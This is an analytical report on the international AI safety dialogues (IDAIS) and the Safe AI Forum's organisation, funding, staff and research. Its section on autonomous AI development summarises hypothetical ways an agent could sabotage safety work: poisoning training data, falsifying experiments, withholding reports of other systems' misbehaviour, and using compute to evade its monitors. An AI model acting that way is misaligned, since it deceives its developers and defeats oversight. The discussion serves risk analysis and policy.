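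The comparison is persuasive about timing. In both fields, a developer can release a new model in a day, while a water company or a health ministry needs years to replace equipment. If governments wait for the first serious attack, the capability will already be widespread.

The comparison with cybersecurity is weaker as a guide to how a biological attack would unfold. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, and an organisation with good backups can often recover, whereas vaccinating a population takes longer and deaths are irreversible. Defenders do have one advantage in biology, because attackers need physical materials that suppliers can refuse to sell. Governments would learn less from a few years without a biological disaster than from a few quiet years in cybersecurity, where smaller attacks are frequent enough to show whether defences are working.

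The signatories added an argument for people who care mainly about AI's benefits. They wrote that the Chernobyl disaster devastated the nuclear industry and still harms its reputation, although modern reactors are much safer. A catastrophe involving one company's model could likewise make the public lose trust in every company, which gives careful developers a reason to support rules for careless ones.

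### The forecast for April 2027

The London statement predicts that, if current trends continue, non-state actors with "minimal capacity" will gain access to certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. This is the most testable claim in any of the five statements. The year ends in April 2027, so as of October 2026 it is too early to say the prediction has failed, though it may already have come true.

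Anyone who wants to score the proposal must first decide what "minimal capacity" means. The English phrase could refer to skill, money or both. Tsinghua University's English summary refers to minimal *technical* capacity, but the official Chinese translation refers to actors with extremely limited *resources*. A rich criminal who cannot program would fit the summary but not the translation.

The versions also define non-state actors differently. The English version includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese version defines them as actors without a government's authorisation. A private company that breaks into foreign networks under a government contract could therefore be a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one. The difference could matter a great deal if China and the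 United States tried to cooperate on this basis, because they would first have to agree on which hackers were working for a government.

The phrase "certain state-level capabilities" is even vaguer. States' intelligence services can find unknown flaws, stay hidden in a network for months and shut down a power grid. An amateur who could only find unknown flaws would arguably make the prediction true, but would be much less dangerous than one who could do all three.

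The best evidence for the prediction is the speed at which AI systems are improving. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), which brings governments and other organisations together on global problems, reports in a white paper that one measure of AI's cyber abilities was doubling every 4.7 months as of early 2026, compared with an estimate of eight months in late 2025. Over the year covered by the forecast, the measure would rise nearly sixfold at the faster rate and almost triple at the slower one. Either way, an ability just beyond the best models in April 2026 could be well within reach of their successors a year later.

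But the prediction is about the capabilities people can access, not those of the best models. If developers restrict their most capable models to verified defenders, the models may reach state level while amateurs still can't use them. The restriction stops helping if a company then releases an open-weight model with similar abilities. The London signatories also recommended measures that would make their forecast less likely to come true, so if it fails, that could mean either that they exaggerated the danger or that someone took their advice.

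Official evaluations in which specialists test a model against a practice network show what the model can do when experts use it. To test the London prediction, evaluators would have to compare the results of beginners who had the model with those of beginners who didn't. An attack on a hospital would show that someone was able to carry it out, but investigators might never learn how skilled the attacker was or how much the model contributed. The strongest confirmation would be a case in which police caught an attacker with little training and recovered the record of what the model had done.

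The signatories also predicted damage, which is a separate claim because an amateur could gain the ability to shut down a water system and never use it. The Chinese text is firmer about some damage, calling it hard to avoid where the English calls it likely. At the end of the statement, the Chinese is weaker, calling major damage in the coming year only possible where the English calls it likely. The English also refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the Chinese refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The differences in these figures look like translation errors rather than a compromise, since the Chinese text has the lower figure for money but the higher one for lives.

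### The move from loss of control to misuse

IDAIS had addressed misuse before the London meeting. Two of the five Beijing red lines concern weapons and cyberattacks, and the Venice statement mentions malicious use alongside loss of control. London put more emphasis on misuse and widened the scope, since its cyber priorities also apply to models that only give an attacker guidance, which the Beijing red line on cyberattacks does not cover.

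Misuse by third parties is easier for rival governments to discuss than loss of human control. An official who doubts that software could escape human control can still fear that a terrorist will use it to shut down a port. Neither the American nor the Chinese government gains when terrorists acquire new weapons, and an attacker could use a model from one country to damage the other. The signatories call such misuse a "common threat" and say the two countries have a particular responsibility to coordinate the response.

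The signatories also wrote that frontier systems were already finding and exploiting flaws in major software, so they could base their call for action on something that had happened. Other experts were paying more attention to misuse too. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the growth of misuse as one reason for updating a list of research priorities drawn up only a year earlier.

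Safety researchers' expertise is still relevant after the change of subject. The Paris Peace Forum treats a person's misuse of a model as primarily a problem for AI safety, which supplies many of the defences. A classifier that detects requests for help with a virus can work in much the same way whether the request comes from a person or another AI system. But some work on loss of control has no equivalent in misuse. Verifying users' identities does not address the problem of a model misleading its own developer, which was the subject of the whole Shanghai meeting. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the international report that Bengio chairs, also puts malicious use and loss of control in separate categories.

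The London signatories also limited their warning to non-state actors, which left out governments that use AI to attack each other's hospitals or power grids. Chinese and American experts would have found it much harder to sign a joint text that criticised those governments. The London proposals are also more modest than the earlier ones. The statement does not mention red lines, closing markets to countries with weak rules, a new international body to oversee AI, or spending a third of research budgets on safety. It relies mainly on national authorities, developers and agreements between them.

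That may make the proposals more likely to succeed, since a government can test models or protect its power grid without waiting for a treaty. It is unclear whether cooperation on misuse would lead to cooperation on loss of control. Governments that learn to share warnings about criminals might later use the same channels to report a model that had escaped. But they might also decide that vetting users and strengthening networks had dealt with the AI problem, and lose interest in loss of control.

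Loss of control remained part of political discussion in the meantime. DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University collection of expert commentary, identifies a speech by Xi Jinping at the July 2026 WAIC as his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI, though its contributors were unsure that he meant what safety researchers mean by it. The conference's statement, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), names frontier AI as a potential threat to critical infrastructure, which is closer to the London theme.

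### Meetings after London

London was the most recent of five dialogues when Tsinghua University published its account on 3 June 2026. Singapore had held an international scientific exchange on AI safety in May, as part of a separate series that began in April 2025. Some of the Shanghai signatories contributed to the consensus from that exchange. The Singapore participants set priorities for researchers, whereas IDAIS participants mostly address governments and developers.

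## Who runs, oversees and pays for the Safe AI Forum?

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF) and run it with a small staff. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, sits on its board. Three known funders have committed about $2.7 million to SAIF. More than four-fifths of that comes from two of them, which also support many other groups working on extreme AI risks, including some whose members attend or host the dialogues.

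### From a FAR.AI project to a separate charity

Heide and McGurk founded SAIF in late 2023, according to *Head of Events (Safe AI Forum)* (2024), an April job advert. SAIF was then a project inside FAR.AI, its fiscal sponsor. FAR.AI would employ the new head of events, who could work at its Berkeley offices and ask it to sponsor a visa. The head of events would choose venues, negotiate with suppliers and manage the budget, but the contracts were presumably FAR.AI's, so it would have owed any cancellation fees.

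FAR.AI has given different dates for SAIF's separation. Its events page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, puts the separation in "the latter half of 2024", but FAR.AI announced the completed transfer only on 1 May 2025, in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*. Its profiles of SAIF's staff also date the independent non-profit to 2025.

According to the announcement, SAIF first obtained its own 501(c)(3) status, and the two teams then began to move its activities out of FAR.AI. The events page may therefore refer to the beginning of this process and the announcement to the end.

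Other records also suggest a gradual handover. *Fynn HEIDE* (2025), a Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) biography dated 26 April, five days before the announcement, gives Heide two titles. He is executive director of SAIF in the heading, but "Project Director" of a project that FAR.AI sponsors in the text.

The grant records show a similar overlap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors on grants, lists two grants for 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. One was for SAIF and went to FAR AI, Inc. The other was for the dialogues and went to SAIF under its legal name, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute. The new charity could apparently receive money while its parent, FAR AI, was still receiving money for it.

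This evidence isn't conclusive, because the fund's list gives the year of each funding round, not the date of payment, and conference biographies are often out of date. But May 2025 is the better date for SAIF's independence, because FAR.AI announced then that the work was finished. The sentence on the events page is garbled ("spinning out towards into an independent entity") and may have lost a few words in editing.

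Since the separation, SAIF's own directors, rather than FAR.AI's, have been legally responsible for it. Heide and his board must account to funders for grants made directly to SAIF.

SAIF also became the employer. In a later advert for fellows, posted by Effective Altruism New Zealand, it offered to hire people through Deel, a company that handles employment contracts in more than 160 countries. The 2024 advert had included a preference for candidates in North America, but by the time of the later advert, staff worked in London, San Francisco, Boston, Toronto and New York, and fellows could live anywhere.

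After becoming independent, SAIF took on administrative work that a sponsor would otherwise do or share. In December 2025, it advertised for a second operations generalist. Harsimran wrote in *The Safe AI Forum is hiring an Operations Associate/Specialist* that the recruit would spend about 40 per cent of their time on hiring, 30 per cent on internal systems and 30 per cent on daily administration.

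### The founders and staff

Heide studied China's technology policy for several years before he founded SAIF. According to FAR.AI's profile, *Fynn Heide*, he worked on Chinese data and technology policy at two consultancies, Sinolytics and Trivium China, and at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a think tank in Berlin. He then studied technical progress and AI policy in China at GovAI, a British research organisation. McGurk previously worked at Meta and Deloitte and has a degree in philosophy and computer science from the University of British Columbia.

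The table lists the staff whose roles are on record. The last column gives the latest evidence that each person worked at SAIF.

| Person | Role | Earlier work | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fynn Heide | Executive director | GovAI; research on Chinese technology policy | March 2026 |
| Conor McGurk | Managing director | Meta; Deloitte | 2025 or later |
| Saad Siddiqui | Senior AI policy researcher | Bain, a management consultancy; GovAI | July 2026 |
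| Isabella Duan | Senior AI policy researcher | Internships at Google DeepMind and GovAI | 2025 or later |
| Lilian Hughes | Head of events | Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI | 2025 or later |
| Harsimran | Operations | Not stated | December 2025 |

Only Heide and Siddiqui have dated evidence from 2026. Heide led SAIF's delegation to Tsinghua University that March, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Siddiqui under SAIF among its participants. The entries for McGurk, Duan and Hughes rest on undated FAR.AI profiles, which must be from 2025 or later because they mention the separation. FAR.AI writes that all three "worked with us", referring to their time at FAR.AI, and lists their SAIF titles as current. None of the six is known to have left, but the evidence for most of them is too old to show whether they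 still worked there in October 2026.

The December 2025 job adverts describe a team of nine in Britain and the United States, possibly including the new recruit. *The Safe AI Forum is hiring an Events Associate* (Thomson, 2025) advertises a second post, so the team may have grown to ten or eleven by the spring of 2026.

Siddiqui looked for areas where China and the West might cooperate while he was at GovAI, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Saad Siddiqui*. He has a master's degree from Tsinghua, where Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang work. Foresight Institute's *Saad Siddiqui* lists him as an affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which co-hosted the London dialogue. Duan worked on ways to evaluate the social effects of frontier models, and *Isabella Duan* lists her as a co-founder of the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory.

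FAR.AI's profile, *Lilian Hughes*, lists jobs with the Australian High Commission in London, the Edinburgh International Culture Summit and the British Film Institute. That experience is useful for a meeting where the guests may include a former head of state. The advert for Hughes's assistant mentions translation, venues and ground transport, so the dialogues probably use interpreters or translators.

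Three of the six spent time at GovAI. This helps a small team work together, since they already know the same arguments and many of the same experts, but they may also share assumptions. A researcher who learned at GovAI to treat loss of control as a central problem is less likely to question whether the next dialogue should focus on it. SAIF values experience in China in its job adverts, but the adverts mention no staff there, so it probably depends on its host partners for much of the local work when it holds meetings in Beijing or Shanghai.

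### The board

The board of a US charity appoints its chief executive, approves its budget and can replace its management. FAR.AI's announcement names only one of SAIF's directors, Adam Gleave, who was to provide "continuity and strategic guidance".

Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, joined the board "in a personal capacity", so he does not represent FAR.AI there. As a director, he must act in SAIF's interests. If SAIF considered paying FAR.AI to organise an event, he would ordinarily have to declare his interest and leave the decision to others.

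The two organisations can also compete for money. Tallinn funded both in the same 2024 round, with $383,000 for FAR.AI and $580,000 for SAIF. If a funder will fund only one of them, advice that helps SAIF's application could lose Gleave's own organisation a grant.

He also signed the first four statements, so he has been a participant in the dialogues, the head of the organisation that sponsored them and a director of the charity that runs them. This gives him detailed knowledge of the project but makes him a poor check on it if he is the only director with much say. A board with several members from outside AI safety would be a better check. It is unclear how many directors SAIF has or whether any are Chinese.

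### The known grants

The funders' records show five or six awards, depending on whether Open Philanthropy's two grants, which it reports as a single total, are counted as one award or two.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Recipient on record | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2024 round | 2024 | $580,000 | FAR AI, Inc. | General support of SAIF |
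| Jaan Tallinn, through the same fund's Initiative Committee | 2024 | $500,000 | Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute | General support of the dialogues |
| Open Philanthropy, two grants | Probably 2025 or earlier | $1,167,513 | Safe AI Forum | Work on AI policy |
| Packard Foundation | 2025 | $300,000 | SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute | The dialogues |
| Packard Foundation | 2026 | $150,000 | SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute | Core support for the dialogues |
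| **Total** | | **$2,697,513** | | |

The largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It provided 43 per cent of the known funding, Tallinn 40 per cent and Packard 17 per cent. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* places its grants in the organisation's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, but the summary uses the old name, so the grants probably predate the change.

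The two Packard Foundation grants each last 12 months, and the second is half the size of the first. Packard moved its support from "Special Initiatives" to a programme on democracy, rights and governance, which may mean that its support for the dialogues is now more settled. It says the 2026 grant is meant to bring leading scientists together to mitigate risks from AI.

Tallinn's larger grant came from a process in which twelve advisers estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). For example, an adviser might value SAIF's first $200,000 highly, because without it there would be no dialogue, and the next $200,000 much less, because it would pay for a few extra workshops. Tallinn similarly estimated how useful it would be to let each adviser allocate more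 of his money. Software combined the two sets of estimates, and he could adjust the final amounts.

The fund divided the advisers into a main track of six, a "fairness" track of three and a "freedom" track of three. The main track recommended $545,000 for SAIF and the other two recommended nothing. A calculation that averaged all the advisers' estimates added $36,000, which brought the total to $580,000 after rounding. SAIF had already received $40,000 through an earlier, faster grant.

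It was the sixth-largest award in a round of about $19 million. SAIF's support came almost entirely from one part of the process, with zeros from the other two tracks. The advisers on those tracks had less money to give and different priorities, so the zeros don't necessarily mean that they disliked the dialogues.

The fund warned that some recommended grants might not go ahead for practical reasons, so the $1.08 million from Tallinn is best read as money he intended to give. The fund's records don't show when SAIF received it. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 round includes a grant for SAIF, which may not have applied or may still have had money from 2024.

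### Money that passed through FAR.AI

In funders' records, the $580,000 is the only grant for SAIF that went to FAR.AI. Some of Open Philanthropy's money may also have gone there if it arrived before the separation.

It is harder to say who paid for the meeting at Ditchley Park, which took place before SAIF existed. Tallinn gave FAR.AI $464,000 in the fund's round for the second half of 2023, when the meeting was held. This was general support, which a charity can spend on any of its work. If FAR.AI spent its own money on the meeting, some of it may have been Tallinn's, but a list of grants would not show this. The Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI may also have contributed.

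Fiscal sponsors commonly keep a percentage of the money they handle to pay for accounting, insurance and staff time. FAR.AI's terms are not on record. If it charged 10 per cent, a common rate, it would have kept $58,000 of the $580,000 and left SAIF with $522,000.

### What the grants leave unexplained

The known grants probably do not cover all of SAIF's spending. Its job adverts offered salaries of between about $69,000 and $140,000 a year. At those rates, nine employees would cost between $620,000 and $1.26 million a year before taxes, travel and events. Packard's $150,000 is the only known grant from 2026, so SAIF must either have been spending money from earlier grants that year or have funders who have not announced their support.

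A shortage of money may also have limited the number of dialogues. In April 2024, SAIF expected to run two a year. It held two in 2024, but only one in 2025 and one in the first half of 2026. The difficulty of scheduling senior scientists could explain this equally well.

It is also unclear what the host partners contribute, which is a more important gap. A partner might lend a building, pay for hotels and meals, or provide only its name and contacts. For example, if Nicolas Berggruen lent his Venice building for free, SAIF saved a large sum that would not appear in any list of grants.

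The question of who paid is most sensitive for the meetings in China. If the Beijing Academy of AI, which has state funding, paid the hotel bill in March 2024, Chinese public money helped fund a meeting whose participants asked governments to restrict AI. That would not make their statement wrong, and host institutions often pay for conferences. But critics in Washington would want to know, and if SAIF does not tell them, they are likely to suspect something worse than the truth.

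None of the figures in the table comes from a US tax return. SAIF's tax returns (Form 990) would show what share of its income came from the known grants, who else sits on its board and what its senior staff earn. They would probably not show who else gave money, because charities like SAIF can usually keep donors' names out of the public version.

SAIF's return for 2025, the year it took over its own staff, may also be due as late as November 2026. Charities normally have until the middle of the fifth month after their financial year ends to file, and they can ask for six more months. November would be the deadline if SAIF's year ends in December and it asked for the extra time.

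### Do the funders shape the agenda?

A sceptic could conclude from this list of grants that the dialogues exist because a few rich people worry about AI catastrophe. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site about long-term risks, mentions critics with a similar concern, that funding across the field of AI safety is concentrated around Coefficient Giving. SAIF is a good example of concentrated funding, because two funders provided 83 per cent of its known money.

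Funders can influence SAIF's work without dictating any of it. Suppose SAIF's staff are considering two subjects for the next dialogue: AI systems that deceive their developers, and governments that use AI to watch their citizens. They know their main funders have programmes on the first subject. They might choose it without asking anyone, because a successful meeting on it would make the next funding application easier.

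The funders' influence also extends beyond SAIF. In 2024, Tallinn gave $4 million to Mila, the institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. In 2025, he gave $311,000 to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which co-hosted the London dialogue the following April. He is also a director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, according to its *Our people*. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the Ditchley statement.

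Open Philanthropy's grants follow a similar pattern. It gave $2.5 million to GovAI, where three of SAIF's staff once worked, and provided the $12 million that funds FAR.AI's own grants, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page. The two main funders are also more closely linked now that Moskovitz has joined Tallinn as a donor in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Mila, FAR.AI and an Oxford research group have different staff and opinions, but they share some donors, so their support for a statement may not amount to three independent endorsements.

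Some proposals in the statements also match the funders' other interests. The Venice signatories suggested checking mechanisms in chips in 2024, and that same year Tallinn gave about $2.7 million to four projects in a funding round for such mechanisms. In 2025, he gave $1.5 million to SecureDNA, which provides the DNA screening that the London signatories later wanted governments to require.

These overlaps are weak evidence of influence. Someone who thinks engineered viruses are a serious danger will probably support DNA screening whether or not Tallinn does, and also welcome his money. Showing influence would require more specific evidence, such as a grant agreement that names a subject or a draft that changed after a funder read it, and there is no public sign of either.

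The best reply to the objection is that the scientists held these views before SAIF received any known grant. By then, the four founding conveners had signed the Ditchley statement, and Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang had made similar demands in a separate article. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists for 2024 to 2026 include no Chinese university, so the two Tsinghua conveners do not seem to depend on Tallinn for their research. Former officials like Fu Ying also have no obvious reason to please him.

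The wording of the grants also supports this reply. Tallinn gave general support, and Open Philanthropy's stated purpose, work on AI policy, is almost as broad. Neither grant requires a particular conclusion. Packard, which has long supported causes far from AI, also provides some money independently of the other two. Almost any charity gets its money from people who already care about its subject, and a malaria charity is not corrupt just because all its donors think malaria is important.

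This reply works well against the claim that funders write the statements, but less well against the claim that they decide which agreements the public hears about. Thirty scientists from China and the West could probably also agree on something about surveillance or the effect of AI on wages, but they have had no comparable series of meetings, staff and press releases to help them do so. The funders helped make this agreement much more visible than others that might exist, even though they did not create the scientists' fears.

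Whether that is a fault depends largely on how likely the catastrophes are. People who believe AI could kill a large part of humanity within twenty years will think the subject deserves more meetings, whoever pays for them, while those who think this very unlikely will see a few donors paying to draw attention to their own worry. More information about SAIF's finances would not settle that disagreement.

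Another of Tallinn's grants is in tension with the 2023 guide's advice that organisers avoid hawkish or dovish funders. In 2024, he gave the Center for AI Safety $300,000 for research relevant to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs American export controls, including those on chips for China. The grant's description does not specify whether the research favoured tighter controls. He also supported the Oxford China Policy Lab, so his grants do not show that he is simply against China. But all three known funders are Western, and a Chinese official who learned of the 2024 grant could reasonably ask what Tallinn hoped to get from the dialogues.

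Accepting Chinese money would balance this but create the opposite problem in Washington. SAIF could instead look for more funders in countries such as Singapore or Switzerland, and publish a full list of its donors, its directors and what each host contributes. Participants on both sides could then see who had paid for their travel, though SAIF would still depend on people who share its concerns.

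## How has the Safe AI Forum's work grown beyond organising meetings?

By March 2026, the Safe AI Forum (SAIF) was publishing research, holding its own workshops and supervising younger researchers. That month Fynn Heide, who had been the press contact for the first statement in October 2023, led a delegation to Tsinghua University as head of SAIF.

SAIF began working beyond meetings early. One copy of its website counts only three dialogues, so it predates the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, but it already lists research, workshops and advice to other non-profits. SAIF's staff also co-wrote two papers that appeared in April and May 2025, within weeks of the final separation from FAR.AI, so they must have done most of the work before it. The advisory work is the hardest to assess because neither SAIF nor FAR.AI names a client. SAIF offers advice to organisations "aligned with our mission",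 and FAR.AI also mentions this work in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

### A workshop on AI systems that build AI systems

The Beijing signatories said that no AI system should improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", but did not specify what counts as approval. SAIF organised a two-day workshop on the risks of such self-improvement for 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) sets out what the group broadly agreed on. Four of the paper's 13 authors worked at SAIF: Heide, Conor McGurk, Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan, one of the two lead authors. Six worked at Chinese organisations, including Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

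The paper defines two thresholds. A developer reaches the first when giving up AI agents would reduce its software research productivity more than dismissing half its engineers and researchers. For example, a laboratory has crossed this threshold if it would lose 45 per cent of its output by switching off its agents, but 35 per cent by keeping them and dismissing half of those staff. A company could estimate these figures itself, but an outsider would find them very hard to check.

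At that point, an agent with aims of its own could sabotage safety work by planting dangerous knowledge in training data, falsifying a safety experiment, or failing to report another system's bad behaviour when assigned to do so. It might also use the company's computers for unauthorised research, such as finding ways around its monitors. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that developers thoroughly understand how they train, test and secure their systems, and that they have tools to detect agents misusing large amounts of computing power.

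The first of these recommendations partly defines approval. Suppose an engineer lets a model train its own successor overnight. If she can only read the model's report in the morning that all tests were passed, her approval means very little. Under the recommendation, she would have to understand what data the model used and how the tests worked, and she could not rely on the model's own assessment without a compelling reason to trust it. How much she would need to understand remains unclear. Gaining that understanding also takes time, which the company hoped to save by automating the work.

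The second threshold concerns agents that could bring about catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would also have to do this with "little compute", which means less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training. If a frontier training run used $200 million of computing, the limit would be $20 billion. This definition is rather odd, because theft is one of the dangers the threshold is meant to address, and few thieves who stole a model could pay that much.

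The paper warned that governments would notice such progress too late. The American and British AI institutes then tested models only before external release, so they could miss a dangerous system that a company was using internally. The paper therefore recommended that developers promptly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. It also recommended that they secure their software against insiders, very well-resourced attackers and the AI systems themselves.

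This is more modest than the Venice proposal for an international body. A Chinese developer would inform Beijing and an American one would inform Washington, but neither government would have to inform the other. That wording presumably made agreement easier. The best-funded attackers are usually states, so in their advice on security, researchers from China and the West were in effect telling companies to protect themselves from Chinese and Western governments alike, though they named none.

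No experiment supports the two thresholds. Clymer and colleagues call them nonbinding communication tools and describe the possible routes to rapid self-improvement as speculative. They also projected that agents might do a week of an expert's software engineering by early 2027, and wrote that most safety practices take over two years to prepare. On that timetable, a developer that began when the paper came out in April 2025 would finish preparing most of them after such agents had arrived.

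### A search for common ground in 44 documents

The other paper is about what the American and Chinese governments might usefully discuss. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares documents that governments and companies in the two countries wrote largely for audiences at home. Siddiqui was the only one of the eight authors from SAIF, though the team thanked McGurk for comments. The project may well have begun elsewhere, since two co-authors worked at GovAI. Siddiqui had held a fellowship there on much the same subject, according to *Saad Siddiqui*, his biography on the Singapore Conference on AI's website. The paper is therefore better evidence of the expertise SAIF hired than of a research programme it designed.

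In April 2024 the team collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. They read them line by line in the original languages and labelled each relevant passage by the risk or governance measure it concerned, producing 430 quotations. They then graded the two countries' agreement on each subject as strong if most or all of the material matched, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings. Two authors graded each subject separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

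| Agreement | Risks | Governance measures |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting a range of interested groups |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing |
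| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing; liability; pilot schemes |

These results are not especially encouraging for IDAIS, because the dialogues are mainly about dangerous capabilities, where agreement was only moderate and sometimes weaker than it appeared. The two countries agreed most on uncontroversial goals such as reliability. A draft Chinese standard mentioned using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped it. A state-linked Chinese think tank tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classed them as forbidden content alongside gambling and pornography, while the American documents addressed how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. On self-replication and escape from human control, Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern and much more American discussion.

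The American half of the comparison was also out of date by the time the paper appeared. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump had since revoked, featured heavily. The authors acknowledged this and argued that some American interests, such as a role in setting international standards, had survived the change of president. They didn't formally measure how consistently different people labelled the same passage, so it is hard to know whether another team would have separated "strong" from "moderate" in the same way.

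Their first recommendation was that the two governments discuss testing models for capabilities that matter to national security. A subgroup could work on keeping advanced AI away from non-state actors, particularly those with significant cyber skills. The subgroup's topic is close to the subject of the London dialogue a year later. Siddiqui's work may have influenced SAIF's choice of subject, but SAIF has not explained that choice, and many others were worried about AI-assisted hackers by then.

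They suggested that IDAIS discuss how AI systems could make AI safer, for example by automating the evaluation of new models. Siddiqui had just co-signed a warning about this use, in which Clymer and colleagues pointed out that an AI system that checks other systems could sabotage the process by failing to report what it finds. The two papers are compatible, since scientists could agree that AI evaluators are useful and then work out when to trust them. But strong agreement in official documents would only help them with the first step, which is the easier one. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly cautioned that dialogue is not necessarily most valuable where there is common ground.

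### Contacts in Singapore and Beijing

SAIF has also taken part in meetings it does not run. Siddiqui contributed to the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025 and took part again in 2026. The conference's website also has a biography of Heide. Neither man's contributions are public.

The 2026 edition shows that SAIF's best-known participants can work together without it, so they would have alternatives if SAIF organised a few bad meetings. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists a 14-person steering committee that includes all four founding conveners of IDAIS. At least four of the other members had signed an IDAIS statement: Dawn Song, Max Tegmark, Xue Lan and Brian Tse. Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and a Singaporean government agency provided the secretariat.

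SAIF's delegation to Tsinghua University in March 2026 is the clearest sign that it maintains relationships in the time between dialogues. According to the university, the delegation held a joint seminar on AI safety at the College of Artificial Intelligence and talked with its dean, Andrew Yao, and other experts. Yao is a founding convener of the dialogues, so a visit to a Chinese institution with no previous tie to SAIF would have been more impressive. The two sides probably discussed the London dialogue, which was a month away, though the university's account doesn't mention this or name the other members of the delegation.

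### Mentoring and communication in a crisis

SAIF's staff also supervise researchers through MATS, an AI safety training programme that had 98 scholars and 57 mentors in summer 2025 (MATS 2025). In MATS's *Fynn Heide, Saad Siddiqui, Isabella Duan*, a page online by December 2025, the three mentors say they are mostly interested in how states could cooperate on very advanced AI, or at least avoid misunderstanding each other. Another MATS notice with the same mentors includes a search for further topics on which China and the West might coordinate. Some of these could end up on the agenda of a future dialogue, although the notice does not mention this.

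Yawen Duan mentors a separate group. While at Concordia AI, he co-wrote the paper on autonomous AI development and led work on the risk framework published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. He has since joined SAIF as a senior researcher. According to MATS, one of his proposed projects is about how Chinese and Western institutions could recognise each other's safety tests. If a laboratory in Shanghai gives a model ten attempts at each hacking task and a laboratory in London gives it only one, the model will probably score higher in Shanghai. Neither government should conclude anything from the difference until the testers agree on a method.

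Another project is about AI incidents and crises. Fellows could draft common categories for incidents, channels for reporting them, and procedures for joint investigations. Clymer and colleagues asked developers to inform only their home governments, and this work could fill that gap.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an IAPS proposal by Karson and Koh that is separate from SAIF's work, explains why existing hotlines are a poor substitute for such a channel. Nobody answered American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an air collision near Hainan in 2001. The two countries' defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Officials at either end may also know little about AI. If an American company's AI agent spread to computers in Shenzhen, Chinese officials who received a vague message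 might think it was an excuse for a cyberattack.

Karson and Koh would give the job to civilian agencies supported by technical experts. Routine exchanges would keep the channel working, and messages would cover only technical facts about shared risks, leaving arguments about blame to diplomats. The Straits Times reported that the two governments have since begun to explore an alert system. SAIF's fellows would be working on a subject that officials now care about, but the MATS notices describe only projects on offer and do not show that anyone has finished one.

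### Press coverage and host partners

Major newspapers covered the dialogues from the start. The Financial Times reported on the Ditchley and Beijing meetings, and the New York Times reported on Venice. Huanqiu, Yicai Global and Pandaily carried news of the Shanghai statement. Tsinghua University and its AIR institute published detailed accounts of the London meeting, but they employ participants, so these accounts are not independent reporting. The range of outlets had widened by 2025, but it is harder to tell whether the amount of coverage grew. The Shanghai meeting also had the advantages of Geoffrey Hinton's presence and a large AI conference that opened the next day.

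Most of the attention went to the scientists. The New York Times called the meetings "a rare venue for engagement" between Chinese and Western scientists, in an article that Portside's *Sunday Science* reprinted. It identified SAIF as the organiser in a single sentence, describing it as a project of FAR.AI, and quoted Gillian Hadfield but nobody from SAIF. This probably suits SAIF, which needs eminent people to accept its invitations, because few Turing Award winners would want to seem part of someone else's campaign.

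The host partners have not risen steadily in rank either. The Beijing Academy of AI, which helped host the second dialogue, was already close to the Chinese government. Later partners were a think tank in Venice, two research institutes in Shanghai and a university research group in London. No partner has hosted twice, while SAIF has organised every meeting since Beijing, so its staff must hold much of the practical knowledge of how to run a dialogue.

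Chinese accounts have also begun to give SAIF more credit. In 2024, Tsinghua AIR wrote that the Beijing Academy of AI had initiated that year's dialogue. In 2026, Tsinghua University described SAIF as the organiser of the whole series. This is only weak evidence that SAIF's standing has risen, because different parts of the university wrote the two accounts and the 2024 dialogue took place in the academy's home city.

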